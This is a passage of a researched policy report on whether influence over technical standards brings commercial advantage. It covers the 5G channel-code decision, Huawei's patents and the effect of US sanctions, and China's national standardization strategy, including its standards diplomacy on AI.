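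Qualcomm and Intel help sponsor the Northwestern University research centre that supported the study. Both companies compete for 3GPP posts, and a finding that chairs earn their positions suits them. The study also doesn't cover what chairs do once they have the job, as Baron and Kanevskaia acknowledge. Experienced chairs could still favour their employers, and might hide it better than inexperienced ones.

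### How 5G got two kinds of code

Qualcomm suggests replacing counting with a feature-by-feature comparison of what each company proposed and what the final specification required. The most famous case is the choice of channel codes for 5G in 2016.

A channel code adds extra bits to a message so that the receiver can correct errors caused by noise. Mobile networks had used turbo codes for data since 3G. These codes were flexible and familiar to engineers, but 5G was supposed to reach peak speeds of 20 gigabits per second, and many engineers doubted that turbo decoders could run that fast without using too much power. There were two main alternatives.

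Low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes date from the early 1960s. Each check covers only a few bits of the message, so a decoder can work on many checks at once, which makes decoding fast. Wi-Fi equipment already used LDPC codes. The objections were that they performed less well on short messages and that 3GPP would need a new design to handle many message lengths.

Polar codes were much newer. The Turkish engineer Erdal Arıkan published them in 2009 and proved that, for a broad class of channels, they approach the theoretical limit on reliable transmission as messages get longer. Suppose a channel loses each bit with probability *e*. Combining two uses of it creates a worse channel, which loses its bit with probability 2*e* − *e*², and a better one, which loses its bit with probability *e*². If *e* is 0.5, these probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. Repeating the step gives four channels, with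 loss probabilities of about 0.94, 0.56, 0.44 and 0.06. After many repetitions, almost every channel is either nearly useless or nearly perfect. The sender puts the data on the good channels and fills the bad ones with bits the receiver already knows.

The standard decoder for a polar code works through the bits in order, because each decision depends on the earlier ones. Working in order is a serious disadvantage for long messages at high speed, and in 2016 there was little commercial hardware with which to prove the critics wrong. With an improved decoder, however, polar codes did very well on short messages.

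Huawei had invested heavily in polar codes and led the companies that supported them. Qualcomm and Samsung were among the main backers of LDPC codes, while the French operator Orange favoured an improved turbo code. Companies that held patents on a code could expect licence fees if 3GPP chose it.

RAN1 took up the question in Lisbon in October 2016. 3GPP's list of documents for the meeting shows that the choice was not simply between Chinese and American options. AccelerComm, a small British company, cited a survey of more than 100 chips in proposing that turbo and LDPC codes be used together. CATT, a state-owned Chinese research institute, submitted two papers on fast decoding of turbo codes and another on the design of LDPC codes. The titles do not show which code CATT preferred, but the institute was working in detail on the alternatives to Huawei's choice.

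The members agreed in Lisbon to use LDPC codes for long blocks of data. They left open which code to use for short blocks, and where to set the cutoff between 128 and 1,024 bits. At the next meeting, in Reno in November, Huawei and a large group of allies argued for polar codes on the short blocks. Opponents replied that phones would then need two decoders for data. RAN1 settled on LDPC codes for all data and polar codes for control information, the short messages that tell a phone, for example, when to transmit. The decision on control messages from the network to the phone was provisional at first, and RAN1 kept simpler codes for very short messages.

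The outcome has a good technical explanation, since each code went where it was relatively strong. But for control messages, 3GPP could have kept 4G's convolutional code, which was familiar and simple to implement. Without Huawei's years of research and its supporters at 3GPP, polar codes would probably not have been a serious candidate so soon after their invention. Huawei therefore changed the text, but it could not get polar codes into the data channel, where the technical case for them was weaker and strong competitors had their own proposal.

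### The backlash against Lenovo

The decision became a political scandal in China a year and a half later, in May 2018, soon after the United States had cut off the Chinese equipment maker ZTE from American suppliers. Posts accusing Lenovo of betraying its country spread on Chinese social media. They claimed that Huawei's code had narrowly lost the vote on the data channel because Lenovo had backed the American code.

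Lenovo answered that it had supported LDPC codes for long blocks in October 2016, in line with its own earlier research, and polar codes in November. Huawei publicly thanked Lenovo for its support in the second round. The criticism continued, and Lenovo's founder, Liu Chuanzhi, published an open letter calling on employees to defend the company's honour. He wrote that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, had told him Lenovo had done nothing wrong.

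Lenovo's accusers also misunderstood how 3GPP works. Companies had shown their positions by co-signing proposals called "way forward" documents, and the group then decided by consensus, without a formal ballot. No set number of signatures was needed to win, so adding Lenovo's would not have given Huawei a winning total. A larger coalition might have made it harder for the chair to find consensus against polar codes, but many companies outside China opposed using them for long blocks.

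### Is there a Chinese voting bloc?

A report on 5G standards (ITIF, 2021) describes the accusation that Chinese representatives vote together for the outcome their government prefers, rather than for the best technology, because they expect punishment otherwise. A proposed US Senate amendment raised the same concern about "block-voting". If the accusation is true, it would undermine the usual assumption that companies in 3GPP check one another because they compete.

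The events of 2016 are evidence against such a bloc, at least at that time. Lenovo opposed Huawei on the most valuable part of the decision, which a company afraid of punishment would be unlikely to do. Lenovo and Huawei were on the same side in Reno, which could have been the result of pressure but could equally have been an engineering judgement, because the question had changed from long blocks to short ones, where polar codes performed better. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need internal correspondence, or a case in which a Chinese company supported a proposal that clearly damaged its business.

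If Chinese companies were pushing one another's proposals through, their approval rates should be unusually high. In ABI's figures, the four Chinese participants in the table had a combined rate of 28.3 per cent, compared with 27.3 per cent for the other seven. Without Huawei, the Chinese rate falls to 19.6 per cent. This evidence is weak, given Qualcomm's objections to the counts, but it does not support the accusation.

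3GPP's voting rules make it hard for a bloc to pass a proposal but fairly easy to block one. Since 2024, each corporate group has been limited to 16 votes in a ballot, with no more than eight through any one regional body. If 100 members voted, two groups with 16 votes each could defeat a proposal, but passing one would take at least five such groups. The limit applies to companies that share consolidated accounts. China's three big state-owned mobile operators publish separate accounts, so 3GPP would presumably treat them as separate groups even if the government told all three how to vote. Companies from one country that voted together could therefore get around the limit, but only in a formal vote, and the radio groups seem to hold one very rarely.

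In the same report, ITIF concluded that 3GPP's governance generally worked well and that conflict was rare. It also warned that this might not last and that smaller bodies with weaker rules could be easier to manipulate. The Lenovo affair is a reason to take that warning seriously. The public put pressure on Lenovo long after its 2016 decision, so the pressure cannot explain how anyone acted that year. But every Chinese company that has taken part in 3GPP since 2018 knows what may happen if it supports a foreign proposal over Huawei's, and that knowledge could affect its choice even without a government order.

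## Whether shaping mobile standards brought technology leadership

Mobile networks are also useful for studying the commercial effects of influence over a standard, because the industry has moved to a new generation of standards about every ten years since the early 1990s. The companies that shaped those standards often did well, but several of them lost their markets, and some of the largest profits went to companies that had contributed little to the standards.

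### GSM and the European suppliers

GSM, Europe's second-generation (2G) standard, best fits the claim that shaping mobile standards brings technology leadership. European telephone administrations began work on it in 1982. In 1987, operators from 13 countries promised to launch GSM networks by 1991, and a European directive reserved radio frequencies for them. ITIF's *Mapping the International 5G Standards Landscape* (2021) describes the requirement to use GSM as a way of favouring European producers. Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland became leading suppliers as GSM spread to most of the world.

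However, an American company, Motorola, held the most patents essential to GSM. It traded licences with Ericsson, Nokia, Siemens and Alcatel, and these five companies supplied most of the early market. Japanese phone makers and other newcomers had few patents to trade, so they faced higher costs, which helped to keep them out. Despite its patents, Motorola was overtaken by Nokia as the world's largest maker of mobile phones in 1998, partly because it had been slow to move from analogue to digital.

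The operators' promise probably mattered as much as the text of the standard. It gave suppliers a continent-wide market before anyone had built a network, and a committee cannot create such demand by itself.

### Qualcomm and CDMA

Qualcomm, then a young company in San Diego, backed a different 2G technology called code-division multiple access (CDMA). With CDMA, many calls share the same frequencies, and the receiver uses a code to pick out the right one. An American industry body adopted Qualcomm's design in 1993, but US regulators let operators choose among several systems, so Qualcomm had no guaranteed home market. South Korea made CDMA its only digital standard. Samsung and LG used that protected market to become large phone makers, although the core technology was Qualcomm's.

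GSM won far more users than CDMA, but both of the main third-generation (3G) standards used CDMA techniques. European and Japanese companies led one, W-CDMA, and Qualcomm supported the other, CDMA2000. Qualcomm lost the contest between formats but still made a fortune, because it owned an invention that its rivals needed and could collect royalties on phones built to their standard. It sold its network-equipment business to Ericsson in 1999 and its phone business to Kyocera soon afterwards, and concentrated on chips and licences.

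North America's network suppliers did much worse. Lucent merged with France's Alcatel in 2006, Canada's Nortel went bankrupt in 2009, and Motorola sold most of its network business to a Nokia joint venture in 2011. Shabeer (2026), in *Ericsson vs Nokia vs Huawei vs Samsung vs ZTE*, reports that those five companies had 96 per cent of the world market for radio network equipment in the first half of 2026. None of them is American. Success in standards greatly benefited Qualcomm but did not save the rest of the American industry.

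### Japan's two attempts

Japan introduced its own 2G standard in 1993, and hardly any other country adopted it. Japanese phones were among the most advanced in the world, and by 1999 customers of the operator NTT DoCoMo could send email and browse simple websites on them. Manufacturers could not sell these phones abroad without redesigning them. ITIF uses the term "Galapagos Island Syndrome" for the result, in which the industry, once among Japan's most vibrant, innovated at home but suffered serious damage.

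Isolation cannot be the whole explanation, because for 3G Japan helped to shape a standard that most of the world adopted. DoCoMo worked with Ericsson and Nokia on W-CDMA and opened the first large commercial network to use it in October 2001. But NEC, Fujitsu and Panasonic still sold little network equipment abroad. DoCoMo had launched before the specification was stable, so its first 3G phones did not work on the European networks that came later. Japanese suppliers were also used to serving one demanding customer at home, while European suppliers already had long relationships with foreign operators. Japan's experience with W-CDMA suggests that influence over a successful standard is not enough to bring technology leadership.

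### TD-SCDMA and WAPI

China's first major mobile standard was TD-SCDMA, a 3G technology that the state-owned company Datang developed with Siemens. The ITU accepted it as one of several 3G standards in 2000, and 3GPP included it in its specifications. In the standards committees, this was a major success for a country that had shaped none of the earlier generations of mobile technology.

The commercial results were poor. China did not license any 3G networks until January 2009, which gave domestic suppliers time to get TD-SCDMA equipment working but left Chinese customers years behind Japanese ones. The government then assigned TD-SCDMA to China Mobile, the country's largest operator, and let its two smaller rivals use W-CDMA and CDMA2000. Almost no foreign operator adopted the Chinese standard, and few foreign phones supported it. Apple did not sell an iPhone for China Mobile's network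 until January 2014, when the operator was already moving to 4G.

Defenders of the policy can point out that 4G and 5G networks also use TD-SCDMA's method of sending and receiving on the same frequencies by taking turns. Chinese engineers gained experience with this method, and China Mobile's size gave other companies a reason to support a similar mode in 4G. But Huawei, the most successful Chinese supplier, did not depend on TD-SCDMA for its rise. Yicai Global's *Huawei's Patent Licensing Income Tops USD800 Million in 2025, VP Says* (2026) dates the company's expansion into Europe to 2004, when it offered base stations with a new distributed design. Huawei's 5G research began only in 2009. The company first won foreign customers with equipment built to standards that other companies had led, and became a leader in standards later.

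WAPI, a Chinese security protocol for Wi-Fi, did even worse abroad. In 2003 China announced that wireless equipment sold in the country would have to use it. Foreign manufacturers would have had to get the encryption technology from a short list of Chinese companies, some of them competitors. The United States objected, and China suspended the requirement in 2004. China then proposed WAPI as an international standard, but in 2006 the national members of ISO and IEC rejected it and approved a rival IEEE protocol that most Wi-Fi devices already supported or soon would.

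China later made WAPI support a condition for approving phones with Wi-Fi. Its control of a huge market was enough to get Apple and other manufacturers to add WAPI alongside the international protocol. People kept using the international protocol, though, because network effects favoured the one that worked everywhere else.

### LTE and the collapse of Nokia's phones

The rival camps adopted a single standard for the fourth generation. Qualcomm stopped developing its own successor to CDMA2000 in 2008 and backed 3GPP's standard, LTE. Suppliers could then sell the same designs around the world, which, as ITIF explains, lowers costs and prices. It also meant that no large supplier could rely on a regional standard to protect it from competition.

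Nokia was among the leading contributors to LTE and owned many of its patents. Its phone business nevertheless collapsed, and Microsoft bought it in 2014. Apple had played almost no part in the earlier standards, and its first iPhone, released in 2007, did not support 3G. Apple took a large share of the industry's profits because customers wanted its software, design and app store, none of which 3GPP standards cover. Nokia kept its patents and its network business, so its work on the standard still had value, though less than a phone that customers wanted would have had.

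### How a specification becomes income

Standard-essential patents are the most direct link between a standard's text and money. A company's engineers develop a technique, apply for a patent on it and propose it to a working group. If the final specification requires the technique, every phone maker that follows the specification needs permission from the patent's owner. ETSI, 3GPP's European partner, asks its members to declare patents that may be essential and to promise licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. It does not check whether each patent is valid or essential. The phone maker and the patent owner then negotiate, usually over a price per phone for the owner's whole portfolio. If they cannot agree, they may end up in court.

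Patent counts are no more reliable than counts of contributions, because companies declare their own patents and some patents matter far more than others. ITIF found that Huawei, Samsung, Qualcomm, Ericsson or Nokia could rank first in 5G, depending on the data used.

The income also goes to whoever owns the patent, even if the owner had no part in developing the standard. After Nortel's bankruptcy, Apple, Microsoft and four other companies paid $4.5 billion for its patents. Governments can also change the royalties without any change to the standards. In 2015 China's competition authority fined Qualcomm $975 million, and Qualcomm agreed to calculate its royalties on only 65 per cent of the price of phones sold for use in China.

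### What the royalties are worth

Huawei's published royalty rate gives an estimate of how much a strong position in 5G can earn. ABI Research's *What's Huawei's New Patent Strategy?* reports a cap of $2.50 per 5G phone, which is lower than the rates of Qualcomm, Nokia and Ericsson. Qualcomm's published rate for its essential patents in such phones is 3.25 per cent of the phone's price, counting only the first $400, so the most it can charge is $13 per phone.

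Volumes are harder to establish. In November 2025 Digitimes reported that Huawei had licensed more than 2.7 billion 5G devices. LiveNews.co.nz's *Invent to Excel, Open to Empower* (2026), a Huawei press release, puts the number using its patents at more than 3.2 billion by the end of 2025. If the earlier total was for the end of 2024, the difference is about 500 million devices in a year. Treating all of them as phones, and assuming that Huawei collected the full rate on each, gives

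500 million × $2.50 = $1.25 billion a year.

Huawei actually received about $800 million from patent licensing in 2025, including fees for Wi-Fi, video and other technologies as well as 5G. Discounts explain part of the gap. Companies that own patents also trade licences with Huawei and pay only the difference, and some of the 500 million devices are not phones.

The table compares these sums with what companies earn from selling products. The estimate for Huawei's network equipment is based on a market worth roughly $87 billion in 2025 and Huawei's share of almost a third, both from TelecomTV's *Huawei still the one to catch in global telco tech sector*. Qualcomm's results come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *高通第四季度营收同比下降8%，汽车业务营收增89%首破20亿美元* (2026).

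| Source of revenue | Amount |
|---|---|
| Huawei's patent licences, all technologies, 2025 | about $0.8 billion |
| Huawei's 5G royalties at the full rate on 500 million phones | $1.25 billion |
| Qualcomm's patent licences, fiscal 2026 | $5.6 billion |
| Qualcomm's phone chips, fiscal 2026 | $24.1 billion |
| Huawei's telecom network equipment, 2025 | a little under $29 billion |
| Sales of 500 million phones at an assumed $400 each | $200 billion |

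Huawei's licensing revenue was about 0.6 per cent of its total revenue and less than 3 per cent of its research and development spending. Qualcomm earned $37.2 billion from all its chips, nearly seven times what it earned from licences, though licensing is more profitable because supplying another licence costs little.

Royalties don't reflect the full value of standards work. Engineers who help write a specification know early what it will require and can start designing chips and base stations before their competitors do. A company's accounts don't show this advantage separately, because it appears in product revenue along with the effects of good engineering, low prices and loyal customers.

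### Huawei under American restrictions

Huawei is the hardest case for both sides to explain. It submitted more documents to 3GPP than anyone else, got polar codes adopted for the 5G control channel, and became one of the largest owners of 5G patents. Then the United States tried to cut it off from the technology it needed to make its products.

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a licence to export controlled American technology to it. The department added another 46 Huawei affiliates in August (Baburajan, 2026, *Huawei Convicted on 10 Criminal Charges in US Trial Over Iran Business*). In 2020 it extended the controls to chips made abroad with American tools, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped making Huawei's phone processors. Huawei's revenue fell from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021, partly because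 it had sold its Honor phone brand so that Honor could survive. Huawei's strong position in 5G standards could not replace the lost chips, because the specifications describe how a phone must communicate, but making one still requires access to a factory.

Several governments also kept Huawei out of their 5G networks, including Australia from 2018, Britain and Sweden from 2020, and Canada from 2022. They cited security concerns, and Huawei's contributions to the standard did not reassure them.

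Huawei has since recovered, mainly at home. Its revenue reached 880.9 billion yuan in 2025, close to the 2020 level, and about 70 per cent of it came from China. It also led China's smartphone market in the third quarter of 2026, when its shipments rose 17.3 per cent (Baburajan 2026, *China Smartphone Market Q3 2026*). But the recovery has been expensive. Shabeer reports that in the first half of 2026 revenue rose 9.6 per cent but net profit fell 36 per cent, while research spending grew by a quarter.

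Huawei never lost first place in network equipment. The market-research firm Dell'Oro put its share of worldwide revenue at 31 per cent in the first half of 2025, according to TelecomLead's *Huawei hikes share in global telecom equipment market*. Outside China it had 21 per cent, ahead of Nokia's 17 and Ericsson's 16. For 2025 as a whole, TelecomLead's *Global Telecom Equipment Market Rebounds in 2025 with 4% Growth* describes the three companies as fairly evenly matched outside China. With China included but North America excluded, where Huawei can sell almost nothing, its share was 41 per cent. In the first half of 2026 it gained more market share outside China, while Nokia and Ericsson together lost about three percentage points, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Telecom Equipment Market Extends Recovery as AI Infrastructure Spending Accelerates* (2026).

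These numbers reflect much besides 5G standards. Dell'Oro's total includes fibre-optic, broadband and routing equipment, and the growth in early 2026 came mostly from optical links and routers, which have little to do with 3GPP. Huawei was also first in radio equipment alone, where standards should matter more. But it also has an enormous home market, spends more on research than its rivals, and sells products that operators rate highly. Its share in each region depends heavily on whether governments allow it to compete. Huawei's success is consistent with standards leadership helping, but a company with the same products, prices and customers might have done nearly as well even if it had contributed less to the 5G standards.

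Theft is another possible explanation. In November 2026, a Brooklyn jury convicted Huawei on 10 of 12 criminal charges in a case that included the theft of American trade secrets. The US Justice Department said that Huawei had put confidential material from an antenna maker into a patent application. Huawei disputes the legal basis of the convictions. The case does not show that theft produced Huawei's 5G patents, but it is a reason not to treat every patent a company owns as evidence of its own inventiveness.

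Huawei's patents still let it charge for its technology in countries where restrictions prevent it from selling its equipment. Its licensing revenue rose from about $630 million in 2024 to $800 million in 2025. Huawei made its first licensing payment to Qualcomm in 2001, according to TechSpot's *Qualcomm signs its first 5G patent deal with Huawei* (2026), and its yearly licensing income first exceeded its payments in 2021. In total, however, it had paid nearly three times as much as it had received, according to a 2025 company release on PR Newswire.

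In October 2026 Huawei and Qualcomm announced that they would license each other's patents, including those on 5G. Qualcomm will also buy some of Huawei's American patents if regulators approve, according to WebWire's *Huawei and Qualcomm Announce Broad Patent License Agreement*. Huawei's head of intellectual property cited polar codes as a leading example of the company's contributions, ten years after the fight over them in 3GPP. The Korean report *퀄컴, 화웨이에 '첫 특허료'…미국 특허까지 사들여* (김, 2026) notes that neither company has disclosed who pays more. Huawei paid Qualcomm $1.8 billion in 2020 to settle an earlier dispute, so even an equal exchange would be a large change in Huawei's bargaining position.

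### Why Washington let companies talk to Huawei

The Entity List unexpectedly made it legally risky for American companies to work alongside Huawei in standards bodies. US export rules cover technical information as well as goods, so an engineer who explained an unpublished design to a Huawei employee might need a licence. Published information was exempt, but company lawyers could not be sure that the exemption covered every draft, email and conversation in a working group. Some American companies told their engineers to say less or stay away. Huawei's engineers could carry on as before, so the listing, which was meant to weaken Huawei, risked giving it more influence over the standards.

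In June 2020 the Commerce Department issued a rule that let companies share certain technology with Huawei without a licence to help develop or revise a standard. In 2022 it extended the permission to other organisations on its Entity List and added some software and encryption technology, and in 2024 it revised the definition of standards work. The permission does not cover the most tightly controlled technology, and an American supplier still needs a licence to sell Huawei a controlled chip.

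The rule is good evidence that American officials thought absence from the committees would be harmful. They may have been right about the text of the standards, since a company that doesn't participate cannot object to a rival's design. But the government evidently believed it could harm Huawei more by withholding chips than by outvoting it, and the fall in Huawei's revenue in 2021 supports this.

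### Does leadership in standards come first?

Countries with strong technology companies tend to be active in standards bodies. Standards work may have made the companies strong, or strong companies may have more to propose and more money to send people to meetings.

A statistical study of ISO secretariats offers some evidence on the order of events. The researchers followed 12 countries from 2008 to 2016, which together held more than 80 per cent of the secretariats. ISO does not publish past committee memberships, so they recovered them from archived copies of its website. They then sorted the committees into 30 sectors and calculated each country's share of the secretariats in each one. In simplified form, their model was

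*S*ₜ = *αS*ₜ₋₁ + *β*₁*X*ₜ₋₁ + *β*₂*P*ₜ₋₁ + *v* + *e*ₜ

Here *S*ₜ is the country's share of secretariats in a sector in year *t*, *X* is its share of the 12 countries' exports in that sector, and *P* is its number of international patent applications. *v* is lasting differences that the other variables don't capture, and *e* is everything else. The researchers analyzed year-to-year changes, which removes *v*, and used values from earlier years to reduce the bias from including last year's share in the equation.

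A country's share of secretariats in one year strongly predicted its share the next, as one would expect when countries keep secretariats for years. More patent applications also predicted a larger share, but a larger share of trade did not. Adding the value of exports and the number of standards in force did not change this basic result. In separate tests, the link with patents appeared for China and the United States but not for the European countries. China's gains were concentrated in industries that its government had already prioritized.

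So research seems to come before committee leadership, which fits Huawei's history and weakens the case for seeking secretariats as a way to gain technological strength. But the study cannot rule out an effect in the other direction, because it did not test whether winning a secretariat increases a country's later patents or exports. The time lag also does not prove causation, since a government promoting an industry may pay for research first and secretariats soon afterwards, without one causing the other.

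The study also has practical limits. It covers only nine years, a period that included the financial crisis and a rapid change in China's role. The researchers had to match patents, exports and committees through rough industry categories. They measured who ran committees but not whose wording ended up in the standards. Most work on mobile standards also takes place outside ISO.

Studies of individual companies give more support to the view that participation benefits firms. Wakke and colleagues (2016) found that taking part in national standards committees benefited the performance of German manufacturers, but their results for service firms were inconclusive. Selection is a serious problem in such studies because larger firms, and to some extent those that spend more on research, are more likely to take part. Good management might also lead a company both to join committees and to make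 good profits.

Even when a manufacturer benefits from standards meetings, the benefit need not come from influence. A manufacturer that attends learns what its competitors are planning and what the next standard will require, so it can prepare its products in time. That is a sensible reason to take part, but it gives the manufacturer no control over anyone else.

### The start of 6G

6G will provide another test, though not for several years. The ITU agreed on a general framework for it in 2023. 3GPP began studying the radio technology in 2025 and was still comparing possible designs in 2026, as part of Release 20. It plans to write the first full 6G specifications in Release 21 and does not expect to finish them before 2029. The ITU aims to approve 6G standards in 2030.

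A 6G proposal that succeeds now will have little effect on sales until the next decade. Huawei, Ericsson, Nokia, Samsung and Qualcomm already have large research teams and patents from earlier generations, so if they lead again, 6G standards may not be the reason. The effect of standards would be clearer if a smaller company won a major part of the specification and then took customers from these companies, or if one of the leaders lost most of its arguments in 3GPP but kept its market share.

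## China Standards 2035: aims, methods and results

Chinese companies have their own reasons to work on standards, but their government also wants more of the world's standards to come from China, and has set targets, paid subsidies and signed agreements to that end. Officials publish many figures on the posts that Chinese experts hold and the standards they lead, but much less on whether anyone outside China uses those standards.

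### From research project to official strategy

"China Standards 2035" was the name of a research project, though foreign writers often use it for China's standards strategy. The Standardization Administration of China, which represents the country at ISO and IEC, began the project in 2018 with the Chinese Academy of Engineering and another state agency. JETRO (2021), Japan's trade promotion agency, cites a Chinese government notice from that January announcing a forthcoming *China Standards 2035*. Two years of research led instead to a summary of priorities for 2020, according to *A New "Great Game?"* (2022), a study required by the US Congress and carried out by Exovera, a defence contractor's subsidiary. *Three Takeaways From China's New Standards Strategy* (Sheehan, Blumenthal and Nelson, 2021) reports that ministries and local standards offices, which expected to lose power, fiercely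 resisted the project's recommendations.

The official strategy is the National Standardization Development Outline, which the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in October 2021. It is short, at about 8,000 Chinese characters, according to SESEC's *Outline for National Standardization Development* (2022), a translation by a European-funded project that follows Chinese standards policy.

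The *National Standardization Development Outline* (2021), translated by Georgetown University's CSET, sets four numerical goals for 2025. More than half of the programmes and projects on key technologies were to include standards research. New national standards were to take less than 18 months on average, and China was to have more than 50 "standards innovation bases". The "conversion rate" of international standards into Chinese ones was to exceed 85 per cent. None of the four goals concerns committee posts or the use of Chinese standards abroad.

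The conversion rate is hard to interpret. The United States Studies Centre found it unclear whether the target meant adopting international standards at home or turning Chinese standards into international ones. Sheehan and colleagues give the number little weight because officials can broaden what counts as an international standard or as alignment with one. China's market regulator reported a rate of 88.9 per cent for the end of 2025, according to China Daily's *Conversion rate of intl standards hits 88.9%* (2026). A few months later, a former vice-president of China's national standards institute put the adoption rate above 94 per cent, according to SESEC's *China Standardization* (2026).

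Whichever figure is right, a high rate is mostly a sign that China follows standards that other countries led. In the 1990s and early 2000s, it often wrote different domestic standards instead, to keep foreign products out.

### A larger role for companies

The Outline called for the government and the market to become equal sources of standards by 2025, and for the system to be "market-driven and government-guided" by 2035. The change began in 2014, with reforms that let organisations outside the government issue what China calls association standards. By early 2026, more than 8,400 organisations had registered to do so and had published over 122,000 standards.

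Judged by the numbers alone, the reform looks more successful than it is. According to the same former vice-president, Li Aixian, many of these organisations care more about speed and quantity than rigour, and there are more than 400 association standards for drone technology alone. In a survey of 1,533 specialised smaller companies, over half had never helped to write a national standard. SESEC concluded that China met most of the Outline's 2025 targets because officials were working to performance indicators, but that it made limited progress towards standards led by companies. Sheehan and colleagues had expected roughly this. They saw the larger role for industry as a way to strengthen a state-centred system, because no government has enough engineers to write all the standards a modern economy needs.

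The government has followed the Outline with more detailed plans. The first, which has 33 articles in SESEC's summary, set tasks through 2023, and an updated plan covered 2024 and 2025. According to SESEC's *China Charts 15th Five-Year Plan, Prioritizing Tech, Green Growth, and Opening Up*, the current five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, has 48 provisions on standards. Many cover domestic matters such as logistics, vehicle emissions and care for the elderly. Others call for 6G standards and encourage the use of Chinese standards abroad.

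### Subsidies, secretariats and agreements

The Outline calls for subsidies for standards work, as the US International Trade Administration notes in *China National Standardization Development*. Local governments pay many of them. In March 2022, for example, Beijing's Chaoyang District offered up to 30,000 yuan (about $4,700) to any organisation that helped write an international standard. That would pay for a trip or two to meetings abroad, but not the years of attendance that make an engineer influential.

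The subsidies can therefore encourage companies to put their names on documents without doing much to improve them. Exovera found that officials sometimes encouraged companies to split up their submissions, and that foreign experts complained of many poor proposals that solved no real problem. Clingendael, a Dutch research institute, adds that the volume of proposals can slow committees down.

Chinese standards bodies also try to create new committees, which is easier than taking over an old one from an established secretariat. Their greatest success was in smart cities, which use sensors and data to manage services. In 2013 China proposed that a joint committee of ISO and IEC study the subject, and a Chinese institute led the study. The committee voted in Beijing in 2015 to set up a permanent working group. As of 2022, according to Exovera, Chinese experts had held every leadership role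 in the group since it began.

Outside the committees, China signs standards agreements with other governments, especially those in the Belt and Road Initiative, its overseas infrastructure and trade programme. SESEC's *Major Outcomes of China's International Standardization During 14th Five-Year Plan* lists 65 such agreements with 48 Belt and Road countries. An agreement to cooperate does not necessarily commit a country to using Chinese standards, but some go further. For example, China has arranged mutual recognition of its standard for cast-iron pipe fittings with 44 Belt and Road countries.

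This diplomacy now includes AI. China has started joint projects on AI standards with Laos and Cambodia, and set up a working group for ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states. It is studying with Russia how to test the abilities of large AI models. It also attends meetings on AI standards with the BRICS group of emerging economies, and got AI into the 2026–2027 standards plan of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian political and security group.

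Clingendael expects such ties to bring China votes, because countries that use Chinese standards at home are more likely to support them internationally. This is plausible for ISO, where Laos's vote counts as much as Germany's. But ISO does not publish how countries vote, so outsiders cannot easily check whether it happens.

### More posts, especially where places are unlimited

China's presence has grown in all three of the main formal bodies.

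| Measure of China's presence | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO committees in which it participates | 465 in 2005 | 763 in 2024 | United States Studies Centre |
| ISO secretariats | 51 in 2012 | 104 in early 2026 | Exovera; SESEC |
| IEC secretariats | 6 in 2012 | 15 in 2024 | United States Studies Centre |
| Share of submissions to ITU study groups | 29% in 2012 | 53% in 2021 | Exovera |

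China participates in more ISO committees than any other country. At the IEC, however, it ranked sixth in secretariats in 2024, far behind Germany with 38 and the United States with 27.

China does best at the ITU in roles it does not have to compete for. Between 2017 and 2021 it supplied a leader or deputy leader for 56 of the 81 topics under study, but several people can share these roles. Over the same period it chaired two of the 11 study groups, the same number as Japan and South Korea. Getting a text approved at the ITU is also easy once work on it has begun. Of 2,766 items under way between 2017 and 2022, Exovera found only two that the ITU had marked as "not approved". A long list of Chinese-sponsored ITU standards is therefore weak evidence that China persuaded other members.

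### Counting the standards that China led

According to SESEC, Chinese officials reported that the country led 1,079 international standards during the 2021–2025 five-year plan. The same account gives a figure of 532. The two figures must measure different things, because the market regulator's annual figures imply about 225 standards in 2024 and 285 in 2025. If 532 were the five-year total on that basis, only about 20 would be left for the first three years.

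ISO and IEC together published 1,882 standards in 2023. If the 285 standards that China reportedly led in 2025 were all ISO or IEC standards, they would equal about 15 per cent of that output, a large share but far from control. Outsiders cannot easily check the claim because ISO does not publish which country led a standard. It is also unclear how much of the text a country must have written to have "led" it.

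The market regulator counted 78 international AI standards led by China as of November 2026. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) divides them into 29 foundational standards, in areas such as data governance and security, and 49 for particular sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing. Officials did not say how many are finished. Some of the work they cited as progress is at an early stage, including a guide to smart warehouses and a proposed guideline on the risks of generative AI.

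A simple count can also understate influence. Exovera argues that China has concentrated on documents that later standards build on, such as vocabularies, roadmaps and reference architectures (descriptions of a system's parts and how they fit together). Chinese experts wrote the ISO and IEC reference architecture for the internet of things, published in 2018, without holding any formal leadership post in the relevant groups. Whoever defines the terms can affect what later committees think of measuring, but a company can use those terms and still design its product as it likes.

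### What China offers as proof of use abroad

On 1 December 2026 the overseas edition of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published an article on whether China-led AI standards were being used abroad (People's Daily Overseas Edition's *中国牵头的AI标准，海外用起来了吗？* (2026)). The article relies largely on one example, an ISO and IEC standard on managing data quality for AI. The deputy head of the Chinese institute that works on these standards told the newspaper that "relevant EU institutions" had adopted it and that it had become an important reference for checking compliance with EU rules on AI.

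That would be a success, but he named no institution, company or assessment. "Adopted" could mean that a European standards body had reissued the text under its own number. That would not show that a developer had applied the standard, and it would not give the standard any special status under the EU's AI law.

Most of the article is about making standards available. China is translating 78 of its national AI standards into 12 languages, including Khmer and Lao. These are separate from the China-led international standards, which also number 78. An expert quoted on the generative AI guideline said *Chinese* developers could use it in their products and compliance work. An official of the market regulator said Chinese companies still have trouble with certification abroad because laws and standards differ between countries.

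The evidence of use is better in construction. Chinese officials list eight international railway projects built to Chinese standards, including the China–Laos line and the high-speed line between Jakarta and Bandung in Indonesia. On the Indonesian line, the standards cover track gauge, tunnels, signalling and the connections between carriages. This could create lock-in, because Indonesia will need compatible trains and parts for decades. But these are Chinese national standards, and Indonesia accepted them as part of a railway project that Chinese companies helped to build and Chinese banks helped to finance, not because China had won an argument at ISO.

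An American report that Exovera cites found 398 cases of Chinese smart-city technology exports, in 106 countries, by January 2020. These sales could give Chinese engineers experience and authority in standards committees, but a city that buys Chinese cameras has not necessarily adopted a China-led international standard.

The Chinese government may have better information on foreign use of its standards than it publishes. It uses reporting forms to ask standards staff how many of its national standards are used by foreign standards bodies, regional organisations and important projects. Exovera recommended that the US government make extra funding for international standards bodies conditional on their publishing data on uptake.

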